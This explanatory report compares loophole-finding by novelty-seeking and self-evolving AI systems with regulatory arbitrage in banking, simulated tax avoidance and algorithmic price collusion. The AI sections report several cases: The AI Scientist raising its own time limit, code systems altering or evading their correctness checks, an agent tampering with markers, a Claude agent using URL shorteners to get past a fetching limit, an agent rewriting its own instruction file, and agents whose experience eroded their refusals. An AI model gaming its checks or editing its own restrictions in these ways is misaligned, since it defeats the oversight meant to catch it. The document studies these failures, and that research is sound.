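Two of its cases come from automated research. Sakana AI's AI Scientist proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Google DeepMind's FunSearch has a language model write programs that construct mathematical objects. It produced the largest improvement in 20 years on a lower bound in the cap set problem, which concerns sets of points with no three in a line. Four other cases involve Motif, which trains agents to play the dungeon game *NetHack*; ACES, which generates programming puzzles; Rainbow Teaming, which searches for attacks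 on language models; and an agent that plays *Pokémon Red*.

The table also includes a case from outside the collection, Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves code for graphics chips. Sakana announced the system in February 2025 and reported very large speedups. Outside users soon found that some of the code was no faster, and the company acknowledged that the system had found a way around its correctness check.

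| System | Goal or reward | What the check measured | Where the gap lay | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Finish experiments and write papers | Running time, with a two-hour limit | The system could edit the limit | Researchers saw the edits in its code |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Faster code | Whether the code gave correct results | A memory flaw in the test let wrong code pass | Outside users reran the code |
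| FunSearch | High-scoring programs | Match with a stored correct answer | Programs could find and alter the stored answer | Not recorded |
| Motif | Reach a character called the Oracle | Whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player | A hallucinating player sees monsters change shape, sometimes into the Oracle | Researchers reviewed its games |
| ACES | Puzzles for every combination of skills | A second model's list of the skills needed | That model believed comments in the code | Researchers tested it with only three starting puzzles |
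| Rainbow Teaming | Varied prompts that draw unsafe replies | A classifier's score for the reply | Strange prompts confused the classifier too | The archive filled with attacks that didn't work |
| *Pokémon Red* agent | Unfamiliar screens | Similarity to stored screens | Moving flowers and water kept producing new screens | The programmer looked at where it got stuck |

In the first three cases, the loophole had nothing to do with originality. When The AI Scientist's experiments hit the time limit, it raised the limit from two hours to four instead of making them faster. An agent that wasn't built to seek new ideas would have had the same reason to do this. In another run, it made its script restart itself, and the script kept restarting until it crashed. In all three systems, the code being tested could access part of the test, and separating the two better would have prevented the problem.

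Motif is a more interesting case for the novelty hypothesis. Its agents succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at a task that earlier methods had mostly failed. They did it by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, a trick no earlier method had found. The researchers suspect that Motif explored more effectively because it rewarded whatever a language model rated as progress, which exposed its agents to rarer parts of the game. If they are right, stronger exploration found a loophole that weaker exploration had missed. But Motif rewarded apparent progress rather than novelty, and it differed from the earlier methods in other ways too.

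The remaining three systems did reward variety. ACES is designed to fill an archive with puzzles that need different combinations of skills. When it started with only three puzzles, the model that wrote new ones began to add comments listing skills that the code didn't use. A second model, which labeled the puzzles by skill, relied on these comments, so the archive filled up with simple, unrelated programs that were labeled incorrectly. The reward for variety caused this failure, since false labels would have brought no benefit without it. Yet the search found a way to look varied without spreading to new kinds of puzzles. Hiding the comments from the second model solved the problem.

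In Rainbow Teaming, the search favored prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused both the target model and the classifier that judged its replies. This fits the idea that safeguards make more errors on less familiar data. However, the search valued these prompts because of the classifier's score. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares replies, which was harder to fool.

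The *Pokémon* agent got stuck much like an agent in front of a noisy television. It was rewarded for seeing new screens, so it soon left the starting room, but then it stayed in the starting town because the moving scenery kept producing new screens. Raising the threshold for counting a screen as new got it exploring again.

Researchers training simulated humanoids to walk usually end a trial once the robot's body drops too low. In another story from the collection, one team deliberately removed this rule and searched for as many different gaits as possible. The robot fell over at once and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The rule had kept the search away from this behavior, much as the outer walls had kept robots inside the maze.

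### Agents that learn from their own experience

Several recent studies have measured whether self-modification makes a system less safe on average, which anecdotes can't show. The studies tested self-evolving agents, which save notes, tools or procedures from earlier tasks and reuse them, or retrain themselves on their own data. These agents got no reward for novelty and mostly repeated what had worked before, so they are a useful comparison for systems that search for novelty.

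*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested agents before and after they changed in different ways. In one experiment, an agent solved ordinary programming tasks for three rounds and summarized the strategies that worked. With these summaries in its memory, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. In another, a program searched for the best sequence of steps for solving coding problems. The winning sequence generated three answers, then combined them or chose one. This seemingly harmless sequence tended to favor the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was harmful.

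The change could be gradual or sudden. Two models that trained themselves on their own data became less safe gradually over 200 steps. A customer service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then approved an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had linked refunds to good ratings, and its unsafe behavior rose sharply, though a test at round 50 would have given its supervisor no warning.

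Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents gather experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of the harmful web tasks without this experience and 51 percent with it. To check whether any longer prompt would weaken a model's caution, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, and the figure was 38 percent. The increase therefore seems to have come from the content of the experience, which mostly described how to get things done and contained very little about when to stop.

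*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each evolving agent with a twin that could not change itself. Both worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In one example, an agent learned from an early task to include more information in its answers, and later gave a recipient access details they didn't need. Its twin kept those details private. In almost every comparison, the evolving agents completed more tasks than their twins but had safety failures that the twins avoided. That result doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose and repeatedly rewrote the tasks to find cases where the evolving agent failed and its twin did not.

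*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) adds a result for SEAgent, which trains itself to operate a computer. The table lists it alongside figures from Shao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. Higher numbers are safer in the first two rows, and lower numbers are safer in the rest.

| Source | What the agent changed | Measure | Without the change, % | With it, % |
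|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 |
| | Sequence of steps for coding | Harmful requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 |
| *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* | SEAgent's own model | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5 | 55.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o's memory of harmless tasks | Harmful web tasks carried out | 37.0 | 51.0 |
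| | Claude Sonnet 4.5's memory of harmless tasks | Harmful web tasks carried out | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2's memory of harmless tasks | Harmful web tasks carried out | 48.0 | 64.0 |

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that no study has established how common this kind of drift is when nobody is attacking the agent. It recommends giving agents a stream of harmless updates, testing them with the same safety questions throughout, and recording which updates the system kept and which it rejected.

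Drift in these studies often took a different form from spreading, substitution and the advantage of rare strategies. The main safeguard was the agent's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. The agent's experience weakened that tendency, so the safeguard covered less even though the requests stayed the same. An agent that only repeated its past successes could drift in this way, and a reward for trying something different might even interrupt the habit.

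Some simple remedies helped. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful tasks also made agents safer, but the agents then refused some harmless tasks.

Checking each update before accepting it can also block improvements. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the share of accepted updates that made an agent worse, from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, but the agents missed 16.5 percent of improvements, up from none. The check before acceptance agreed with later results on new tasks only about 56 percent of the time. These figures measure lost ability rather than harm to people, but a safety check done before acceptance could have the same problem.

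### OpenClaw

Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents involving OpenClaw, a software agent that people let work in their own accounts. In the first, a user told the agent to ask before acting on an email inbox. When its working memory filled up, the agent condensed the conversation and lost that instruction. It then began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the second, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that guides its behavior, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

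Both accounts are second-hand, and neither agent was rewarded for novelty. The first incident was a failure of memory. The second is closer to the studies of self-evolving agents, because the agent changed the instructions meant to guide it. Both incidents are reasons to supervise long-running agents more closely, but they are not evidence about searches for new strategies.

### Removing the novelty term

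To find out whether novelty causes such failures, researchers could run the same system with and without its novelty reward and count the failures in each version. No published study of self-improving agents appears to have done this. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine by their scores on programming tasks, not by how often they cheated. One version drops the novelty bonus by always picking the best parent, but this also makes the selection no longer random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

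Researchers could start with the side experiment on the markers. Setting the second factor of the weight to 1 for every agent would remove the bonus and leave everything else unchanged. They could then compare how many agents tampered with the markers in each version. They would need several runs of each, since the original result is one cheating agent in one run. The side experiment tested each agent on only three tasks, so repeating it should cost less than repeating the main one. A bonus that compares behavior would be an even better test, because the current one can reward copies of the same trick.

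Until someone does this, we cannot tell from self-improving systems whether exploits come from the search for novelty or from ordinary reward-seeking. Circumstantial evidence points toward reward-seeking. Dharna and colleagues note that very different algorithms find similar exploits. For example, a search for varied gaits produced a robot that moved without using its feet, while evolution for speed alone produced tall creatures that scored well by falling over. In the nearest controlled comparison, from automated red-teaming, rewarding novelty mostly increased the variety of successful attacks but not the success rate.

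### Familiar ideas

Searches that use language models to suggest ideas may also cover a narrower range than their designers hope. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic and found that only about 200 were not duplicates. Expert reviewers still rated the model's ideas as more novel than those written by human researchers, which is possible because an idea can be new to a reviewer even if the model has suggested it many times.

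Training can narrow the range further, as it did for the attackers in Tava's red-teaming experiments. Dharna and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a team at OpenAI trained a language model to write text with a positive tone and took the training too far. The team tried only prompts from fiction, but the model steered every story to a wedding party.

Automated researchers may also produce ideas similar to those of human researchers. The AI Scientist once generated a proposal to study how neural networks suddenly learn to generalize by tracking how far their contents can be compressed. Some months later, human researchers published essentially the same idea, with better execution. Clune suggested that both had drawn on the same existing knowledge. This is only one idea among hundreds of generated papers, but it is consistent with a system that recombines existing literature.

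Returning to an idea can be useful. More than one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive tried to build a more precise editing tool. One version, which replaces an exact piece of text, became the basis for many later improvements. The archive helped because it allowed several attempts at the same thing.

If language models keep returning to a small set of ideas, a search that relies on them will visit less of the behavior space and find fewer of its gaps. That would limit drift by spreading, but it would do less to prevent substitution, because many loopholes are familiar ideas too. For example, raising the time limit is an obvious thing to try when a program runs out of time.

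## Regulatory arbitrage in finance

Banks were getting around rules long before computer programs did, and economists have had decades to study how. Finance also has records of hundreds of firms that faced the same safeguard, only some of which had much to gain by avoiding it. Most of the AI cases lack records like these.

The law professor Victor Fleischer describes regulatory arbitrage as exploiting "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" (abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, 2010). The parties restructure the deal to reduce regulatory costs without much changing its economic substance. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in an era of deregulation. He argues that the calculating attitude behind the practice has since become central to ordinary compliance, and that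 this weakens society's ability to manage shared risks.

### Kane's cycle

*Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011), by the economist Edward Kane, describes regulation as a cycle. Regulators impose a rule, firms avoid it and lobby against it, and regulators write a new rule, which firms also avoid. Unlike in evasion, a firm practicing avoidance obeys the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose.

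*The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2013) includes an example from deposit insurance. The US government insures a depositor's money at any one bank up to a limit, currently $250,000. A company called Promontory runs a network that spreads a large deposit over many banks, so that each piece stays below the limit. With 200 banks, a single depositor can have $50 million insured. More than 3,000 institutions belonged to the network when Kane wrote. Kane thinks wide use protects a practice like this, because the authorities are reluctant to undo an innovation that many people already use.

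Kane also points out that avoidance is quick and re-regulation usually slow. Suppose firms take one year to find a way around each new rule, and regulators take another four to close the gap. The gap is then open 80 percent of the time. If regulators could respond in one year, it would be open half the time. But as long as firms and regulators each keep the same speed, that share stays constant however often the cycle repeats. The cycle therefore explains why a gap is usually open, but it doesn't by itself produce the steady rise that the strong claim about drift requires.

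For that to happen, firms would have to keep getting faster relative to their regulators. Kane argued in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* that they were. He believed that bank managers adapt better than the agencies that supervise them, so when conditions change quickly, firms respond sooner and regulators later. In the example, if firms took only six months to respond and regulators took five years, the gap would be open 91 percent of the time.

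The cycle theory is hard to test because it fits almost any history. A new rule counts as re-regulation if it comes promptly and as delay if it comes late. To measure how much avoidance a rule causes, researchers need to compare firms or countries that faced different rules.

### Goodhart's boundary problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart explains in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that when a rule really constrains firms, it puts them at a disadvantage to competitors just outside its reach, so customers and money move across the boundary. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report he wrote with four other economists, adds that the constrained firms open affiliates outside the boundary themselves.

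The report applies this to "narrow banks", an old proposal for making deposits safe. The government would protect only banks that hold safe, liquid assets and let all others fail. But safe assets earn little, so narrow banks could offer only low interest and few services. Savers would prefer the other banks, which would grow until they provided most of the economy's credit and had too many customers for any government to let them fail.

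In a crisis, the flow reverses as frightened creditors move their money from the unprotected sector to the protected one. This forces unprotected firms to sell assets at low prices, which makes the crisis worse. The share of finance outside the regulatory boundary should therefore rise in good times and drop suddenly in crises. This pattern differs from both the even spread of a novelty search and drift that only goes up.

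Supervisors also can't take it as a good sign when firms aren't trying to get around a rule. The report suggests that the rule may not be constraining them.

Regulating everyone or no one would remove most of the boundary between regulated and unregulated firms. The report rejects both options because it considers total control incompatible with a market economy and expects the results of having no regulation to be politically unacceptable. Banning links between banks and unregulated firms would also be hard, because a foreign bank could provide the same services, or hedge funds could set up their own institution to do so.

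### Moving $100 billion off the books

Banks have to fund part of their assets with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. If the requirement is 8 percent, a bank with $100 billion of ordinary loans needs $8 billion of capital. Shareholders expect higher returns than lenders do. If they want 10 percent a year and short-term lenders want 4, that $8 billion costs the bank $480 million a year more than borrowing the same amount.

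Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied how banks avoided this cost before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A bank set up a conduit, a separate company that bought assets maturing in three to five years. The conduit paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within 30 days, and sold new paper to repay the old. Investors bought the paper because the bank guaranteed repayment.

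The capital requirement depended on the type of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay even if the conduit's assets defaulted, so regulators treated the assets as if they were still on the bank's books. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets had not defaulted. Regulators reasoned that the bank was covering only the risk that investors would stop buying new commercial paper, so they required little or no capital.

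Banks made the second kind of guarantee work almost exactly like the first by choosing how to define default. They typically defined it as a downgrade of the assets below investment grade or a rise in missed payments above some threshold. Both happen slowly, and the paper matured within weeks, so investors could almost always get their money back before the assets officially defaulted.

The table shows the capital requirement for $100 billion of assets, assuming that they would need the full 8 percent on the bank's books.

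| Where the assets are | Share that counts toward the requirement | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's books | 100% | $8 billion |
| Conduit with a US liquidity guarantee, before July 2004 | 0% | None |
| The same, from July 2004 | 10% | $0.8 billion |
| Conduit under Basel II, the international rules that European banks were adopting in 2007 | 20% | $1.6 billion |
| Conduit of a Spanish or Portuguese bank | 100% | $8 billion |

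From 2004, a US bank could therefore reduce its capital for these assets by 90 percent. The reduction was often a little smaller because banks usually added a credit guarantee on 5 to 10 percent of a conduit's assets. At the full 8 percent capital charge, the guarantee would require another $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion of capital.

Regulators had tried to close the gap. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its hidden debts came to light, the body that sets US accounting standards decided that banks should put conduits back on their balance sheets. The growth of conduits stalled while banks waited to see the effect. Then, in July 2004, the banking regulators permanently allowed banks to exclude those assets from their risk-based capital calculations and introduced the 10 percent factor instead.

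US banks also had to pass a second test, which compared capital with total assets and still included any conduit on the balance sheet. A bank could take a conduit off its balance sheet by selling the conduit's expected loss to someone else. Assets of the kind conduits held had rarely defaulted, so the expected loss was tiny, about 0.1 percent of the assets by one estimate. A bank with a $100 billion conduit could sell notes covering the first $100 million of losses, remove the whole conduit from its balance sheet, and keep the risk of any larger loss. Most large US banks did this. It is a well-documented case of a nearest unblocked strategy, because the new arrangement differed from the old one in little more than the feature the rule depended on.

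### Who bore the losses

Conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding in July 2007, twice as much as in early 2004. In August, after a French bank stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, investors began to refuse to buy new paper. By December, the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

Acharya and colleagues found that investors with a liquidity guarantee were repaid in full and that only 2.5 percent of all the paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks that had provided the guarantees took the losses, which the researchers estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion by assuming that the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. At those rates, the $100 billion in the example would lose $5 billion to $15 billion. Capital of $8 billion would have covered the lower figure, but $0.8 billion would have covered less than a fifth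 of it.

Acharya and colleagues found that, among 126 large US and European banks, those with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more conduit paper with liquidity guarantees. A ratio one standard deviation lower went with additional paper worth about 10 percent of the bank's equity, compared with an average of 25 percent across the banks. They found no such relationship for paper with credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but did not reduce the capital the bank had to hold. Banks could have had other reasons to set up conduits, such as serving customers who wanted to sell assets, but this difference between the two guarantees is hard to explain without the capital rules.

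The official capital ratio was much less informative. It had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with the use of conduits, presumably because banks used conduits to keep this ratio up. Between 2000 and 2006, total assets across the sample rose from 1.8 to 2.2 times risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the official ratio. A supervisor who watched only the official ratio would have missed most of this growing gap, but would have seen it by comparing the ratio with a simpler measure that banks were not trying to satisfy.

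Spanish and Portuguese banks, which got no relief from the capital requirement, sponsored no conduits. This fits the idea that banks switch to a substitute only when a rule leaves one open, though two countries aren't much evidence. Closing this gap also didn't make Spain's banks safe. Several needed a rescue in 2012 because of ordinary property loans, which regulators had been able to see.

### Banks that left a loophole alone

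Only very large banks could afford conduits, and almost all of those banks had one, so conduits reveal little about why a firm might pass up a chance to avoid a rule. *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2015) examines a cheaper method, trust preferred securities. A bank's parent company set up a trust, which sold investors shares with a fixed dividend and lent the proceeds to the parent. The arrangement was largely a loan, and the interest was tax-deductible. But from October 1996, the Federal Reserve let the parent count the money as high-quality capital, up to a limit. A bank could therefore buy back ordinary shares, replace them with these securities and take on more debt without lowering its official capital ratio.

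Almost any US bank holding company could do this for more than a decade. Of the 857 in the sample, hundreds never did.

Boyson and colleagues favor the explanation that many banks had nothing to gain. A bank with loyal customers and cheap deposits has a lot to lose if it fails, so its owners don't want more risk than the rules allow. Other banks depend more on individual transactions, have less to lose and would like to take more risk. As expected, the securities were more common among banks with low franchise value (the value of being able to stay in business) and among banks with little capital above the minimum.

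The evidence fit two popular explanations less well. If banks avoided rules because they expected the government to rescue them, the pattern should have depended on the largest banks, but it stayed the same when banks with over $50 billion in assets were excluded. If managers were gambling with other people's money, those who owned more of their bank should have used the securities less, but they used them more.

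Banks that relied on these securities had lower returns in the crisis and were more likely to receive government support. This doesn't prove that the securities caused their problems because, according to the researchers, the banks that chose them were those that wanted more risk.

The study is evidence that firms don't exploit every gap available to them. The gap was legal, cheap and known to everyone, but it mainly attracted firms that the rule was constraining. Other factors may also limit arbitrage. Pollman (2019), in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage*, asks why we don't see more of it and cites Fleischer's list of constraints: legal limits, transaction costs, professional standards, ethics and politics. An evolutionary algorithm that keeps whatever passes a test has no professional reputation to protect, so the restraint seen among banks may not carry over to it.

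### Regulation or technology

A lightly regulated sector can also grow because it does its job better than its competitors. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) tried to separate this cause from regulatory arbitrage in the US mortgage market. They define a shadow bank as any lender that doesn't take deposits and so falls outside traditional banking regulation. These lenders' share of new mortgages rose from roughly 30 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2015.

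The researchers studied four ways regulation became more burdensome for banks in these years, including higher capital requirements, mortgage lawsuits and the closure of a lenient supervisor. Each affected some banks more than others. The researchers compared counties whose banks were heavily affected with counties whose banks were not, before and after each change. Banks reduced lending more in the heavily affected counties, and shadow banks gained market share there, although they replaced only part of the lost lending.

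Technology mattered too. Lenders that operated mainly online made about a quarter of shadow banks' mortgages in 2015. They charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other lenders, or about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan. They were gaining customers despite the higher price, presumably because borrowers valued the convenience.

To weigh the two causes, Buchak and colleagues modeled how banks, online lenders and other shadow banks compete for borrowers. They estimate that regulation accounts for about 60 percent of the growth of shadow banks and technology for about 30 percent, or roughly 12 and 6 of the 20 percentage points that shadow banks gained. The comparison of counties is good evidence that regulation pushed business out of banks, but the exact split depends on the model, because the researchers had to infer each type of lender's regulatory burden and convenience from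 interest rates and market shares.

Shadow banks sold almost all of their mortgages, mostly with a guarantee from government-backed companies such as Fannie Mae. As with conduits, the activity left the supervised sector, but much of the risk stayed with institutions the government protects.

### Private credit and the latest figures

The current worry is about private credit, loans that investment funds and other nonbank lenders make directly to companies. Vigna (2026), in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box*, warns that the Fed has limited information about these markets while banks increasingly lend to them. If private credit funds made large losses, banks could lose money on those loans, much as they did through the guarantees to conduits.

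It isn't clear how much of the growth of private credit is regulatory arbitrage. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) offers another reason for it. Since 2020, private credit has helped finance digital businesses by lending against their cash flows and intangible assets. A software company may own little besides code and customer contracts, so a bank that wants buildings or machines as security would be reluctant to lend to it under any capital rules.

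The broadest figures come from the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The report covers 29 jurisdictions with over 90 percent of the world's economic output. Nonbank finance grew by 9.4 percent in 2024, compared with 4.7 percent for banks (FSB, 2025). Nonbanks now hold $256.8 trillion, or 51 percent of global financial assets.

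These numbers are weak evidence of drift. The category includes pension funds and insurers, which have their own regulators, so its 51 percent share of the world's financial assets is not all unmonitored. Some of the growth reflects rising asset prices rather than new business. The share is also close to its pre-pandemic level, so assets have not moved steadily away from banks since then.

The FSB reports severe gaps in regulators' data on private credit. Work on closing them has started in the United States, where *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026) deals with adding private credit to the official statistics on who owes what to whom. Better statistics would let supervisors see whether private credit was becoming dangerous, without restricting it.

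### Gaps that regulators leave open

Financial regulators created some of the most important gaps in their safeguards themselves, whereas the gaps in the AI cases were almost always mistakes. The Federal Reserve approved trust preferred securities as capital, and four US agencies jointly wrote the 2004 rule on conduits. Kane argues that skilled lobbyists get many loopholes written into the rules and that the industry then treats these loopholes as entitlements.

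Banks can lobby for gaps in the rules that constrain them, but a search algorithm usually has no influence over its safeguard. KataGo's opponents, for example, had to find a blind spot left by its training. The closest AI parallel to lobbying is a system that can edit its own restrictions, as The AI Scientist did when it extended its time limit. Banks also know a rule's purpose and wording, so their lawyers could read the definition of a liquidity guarantee and design a contract to fit it. Ofria's organisms, which stopped replicating during tests, had to arrive at that strategy by chance. Knowledge and lobbying both make arbitrage easier, so the amount of it in banking is a poor guide to how much an uninformed search would produce.

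Other gaps in supervision are deliberate and sensible. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* recommends close supervision only for institutions whose failure would disrupt an important market. A hedge fund above a certain size could either accept supervision or shrink. The authors expect most to shrink and would welcome that, because small funds can fail without hurting everyone else.

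A supervisor who counted funds just below the size limit would find a cluster of them. These funds escape regulation by staying small, as the rule intended. The rule is right to leave harmless funds alone, so they are not in an uncovered region. The report acknowledges a weakness in the recommendation. Many small funds can make the same bet and fail together, and a rule that judges each fund by its size would then be wrong about all of them.

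Activity outside the regulatory boundary can also be useful. Klaas Knot, a former chair of the FSB, said in October 2026 that the benefits and risks of nonbank finance both grow with the sector (Central Banking, *As NBFI sector grows, so do its risks and benefits*, 2026). Even Kane, who considers much of shadow banking an abuse of taxpayers, accepts that nearly all forms of it also bring customers new, better or cheaper services.

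### Simulated taxpayers

Simulated economies can exclude lobbying and legal advice. In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published *The AI Economist*, in which learning agents in a small virtual world gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses to earn coins. Each agent's reward rises with the coins it has and falls with the work it does. At the end of each tax period, a government program taxes the agents' income and shares the revenue equally among them. The program also learns, adjusting the tax rates to improve a combination of total output and equality.

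Some agents learned to pay less tax by alternating between periods of high and low income. For example, suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 100 coins an agent earns in a period and 10 percent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 40 + 40 = 80 coins. One that earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 40 + 10 = 50 on the same total income. If the rates were reversed, alternating would raise the tax from 10 + 10 = 20 coins to 10 + 40 = 50.

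Nobody had told the agents about tax planning or rewarded them for originality. A reward for coins and a tax schedule with falling rates were enough to produce arbitrage, which suggests that it can arise without lawyers or bad intentions. The government saw every coin the agents earned but still collected less tax, because it assessed each period separately.

The tax program was a safeguard that kept learning as the agents adapted. Despite the agents' tax avoidance, its policies improved the combination of equality and output by 16 percent compared with a leading formula from economics. Regulation was therefore still useful in this simulation, although its few house-building agents made it much simpler than a real economy.

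### High prices without an agreement

Competition law has a well-known gap. Authorities can punish firms that agree to keep prices high, but generally not firms that each decide separately to charge a lot. This gap used to seem small because people rarely manage to coordinate without talking, but pricing algorithms may make it larger.

The best-known experiment is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which Emilio Calvano and three other economists published in 2020. They let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of values Q(s, p), its estimate of the long-run profit from charging price p after both firms had charged the prices s in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate and sometimes, less and less often, a random one. After each round it updated the estimate:

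new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit the program has just made, s′ is the new pair of prices, p′ is any price it could charge next, α sets how fast it learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The programs could not communicate, and their instructions contained nothing about cooperation.

The researchers measured the result on a scale from competition to monopoly:

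Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If competitive firms would earn 100 and a monopoly 200, a profit of 185 gives a Δ of 85 percent. The two programs reached about that level in the main experiment. Δ fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to cooperate, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The threat of such a response removes the reason to undercut, which is how human cartels maintain their prices.

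Not everyone finds this alarming. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, and most firms couldn't afford to lose money for that long. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the algorithm in detail in *Artificial Collusion* and saw no immediate reason for concern. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that the outcome depends heavily on how a program learns. Prices can end up near the monopoly level if it learns only from the prices it charges, but they end up close to the competitive level if it also works out what its other prices would have earned.

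The objection about speed is now weaker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices, and the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without special training. But harmless-looking changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices.

There is some evidence from real markets too. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German gas stations after pricing software became widely available. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted it. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in their pricing and couldn't see what the programs had learned, so the result is consistent with collusion but doesn't establish it.

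Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found similar behavior among simulated traders in financial markets, with two different causes. In some conditions, the traders held back because aggressive trading moved the market price and triggered retaliation. In others, retaliation played no role. The traders had all tried aggressive trading at some point, had bad luck, and wrongly learned to avoid trading that way. Both groups earned more than competition would allow, and a regulator who looked only at profits could not have told them apart.

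Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin think that much of what looks like collusion between pricing programs is the result of error. In their simulations, prices were high because the programs had explored too little, not because they were especially sophisticated. If Abada and Lambin are right, these programs ended up in a gap in competition law because they stopped trying new prices too soon, and a stronger push toward novelty would have led them out of it.

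## Restricting where the search may go

Most of the safeguards described so far judge a strategy after someone has found it. The designer of a search can also act earlier, by limiting which candidates the program may generate, test or keep. Every such limit relies on some assumption about behavior that nobody has seen yet.

### Lists of permitted actions

A list of permitted actions rules out anything its writers didn't think of, which a list of forbidden actions would allow. Arbital's entry on nearest unblocked strategies recommends approving conservative categories of strategy one at a time. Starting from every conceivable strategy and subtracting the bad categories would instead leave a set that keeps growing as the system becomes more capable.

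Heroin, cocaine and paid accomplices would all have been off limits from the start if the programmers in Yudkowsky's story had permitted only jokes and taking out the garbage. A permitted list can also be easier to write. For example, someone can list ten approved foods without having to define the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules.

The cost is every good idea that nobody listed. An AI confined to ten approved foods will never invent an eleventh.

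The list can also fail because permitted actions combine. With 20 permitted actions, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of ten, far too many to review. Some single actions are just as hard to review, because approving "send a payment" or "run a program" permits many different behaviors. Claude's use of URL shorteners to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool is probably an example, since it was supposed to fetch pages.

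### A test that every candidate must pass

Minimal criteria novelty search sets a condition that candidates must meet to have offspring, rather than listing what they may do. Lehman and Stanley introduced it in 2010 in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. They see natural evolution as a process that finds many ways of doing the same thing, since every successful organism must survive and reproduce. Their program scores candidates for novelty, as ordinary novelty search does, but a candidate that doesn't meet the condition gets no credit for being different.

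In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or goal-directed search. A criterion such as "finish inside the maze" can replace the outer walls, whose removal had let robots wander off across the plain. Restricting a search can therefore make it more productive if most of what it excludes is useless.

If the criterion is so strict that no candidate passes at the start, all candidates score the same and the program chooses parents at random. The designer may then have to supply a first candidate that already passes.

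The method has a more basic limitation as a safety measure, because the program must run a candidate before it can apply the test. The test can keep a robot that drives off a cliff from having offspring, but only after the robot has driven off.

The criterion also creates a selection pressure that plain novelty search lacks, because a harmful candidate can now reproduce only if the test misses it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidates are harmful and the test catches 90 percent of them. The 550 survivors include 50 harmful ones, or about 9 percent, down from 50 percent. But all 50 have some feature that got them past the test, and their offspring may inherit it, as the offspring of Ofria's organisms did.

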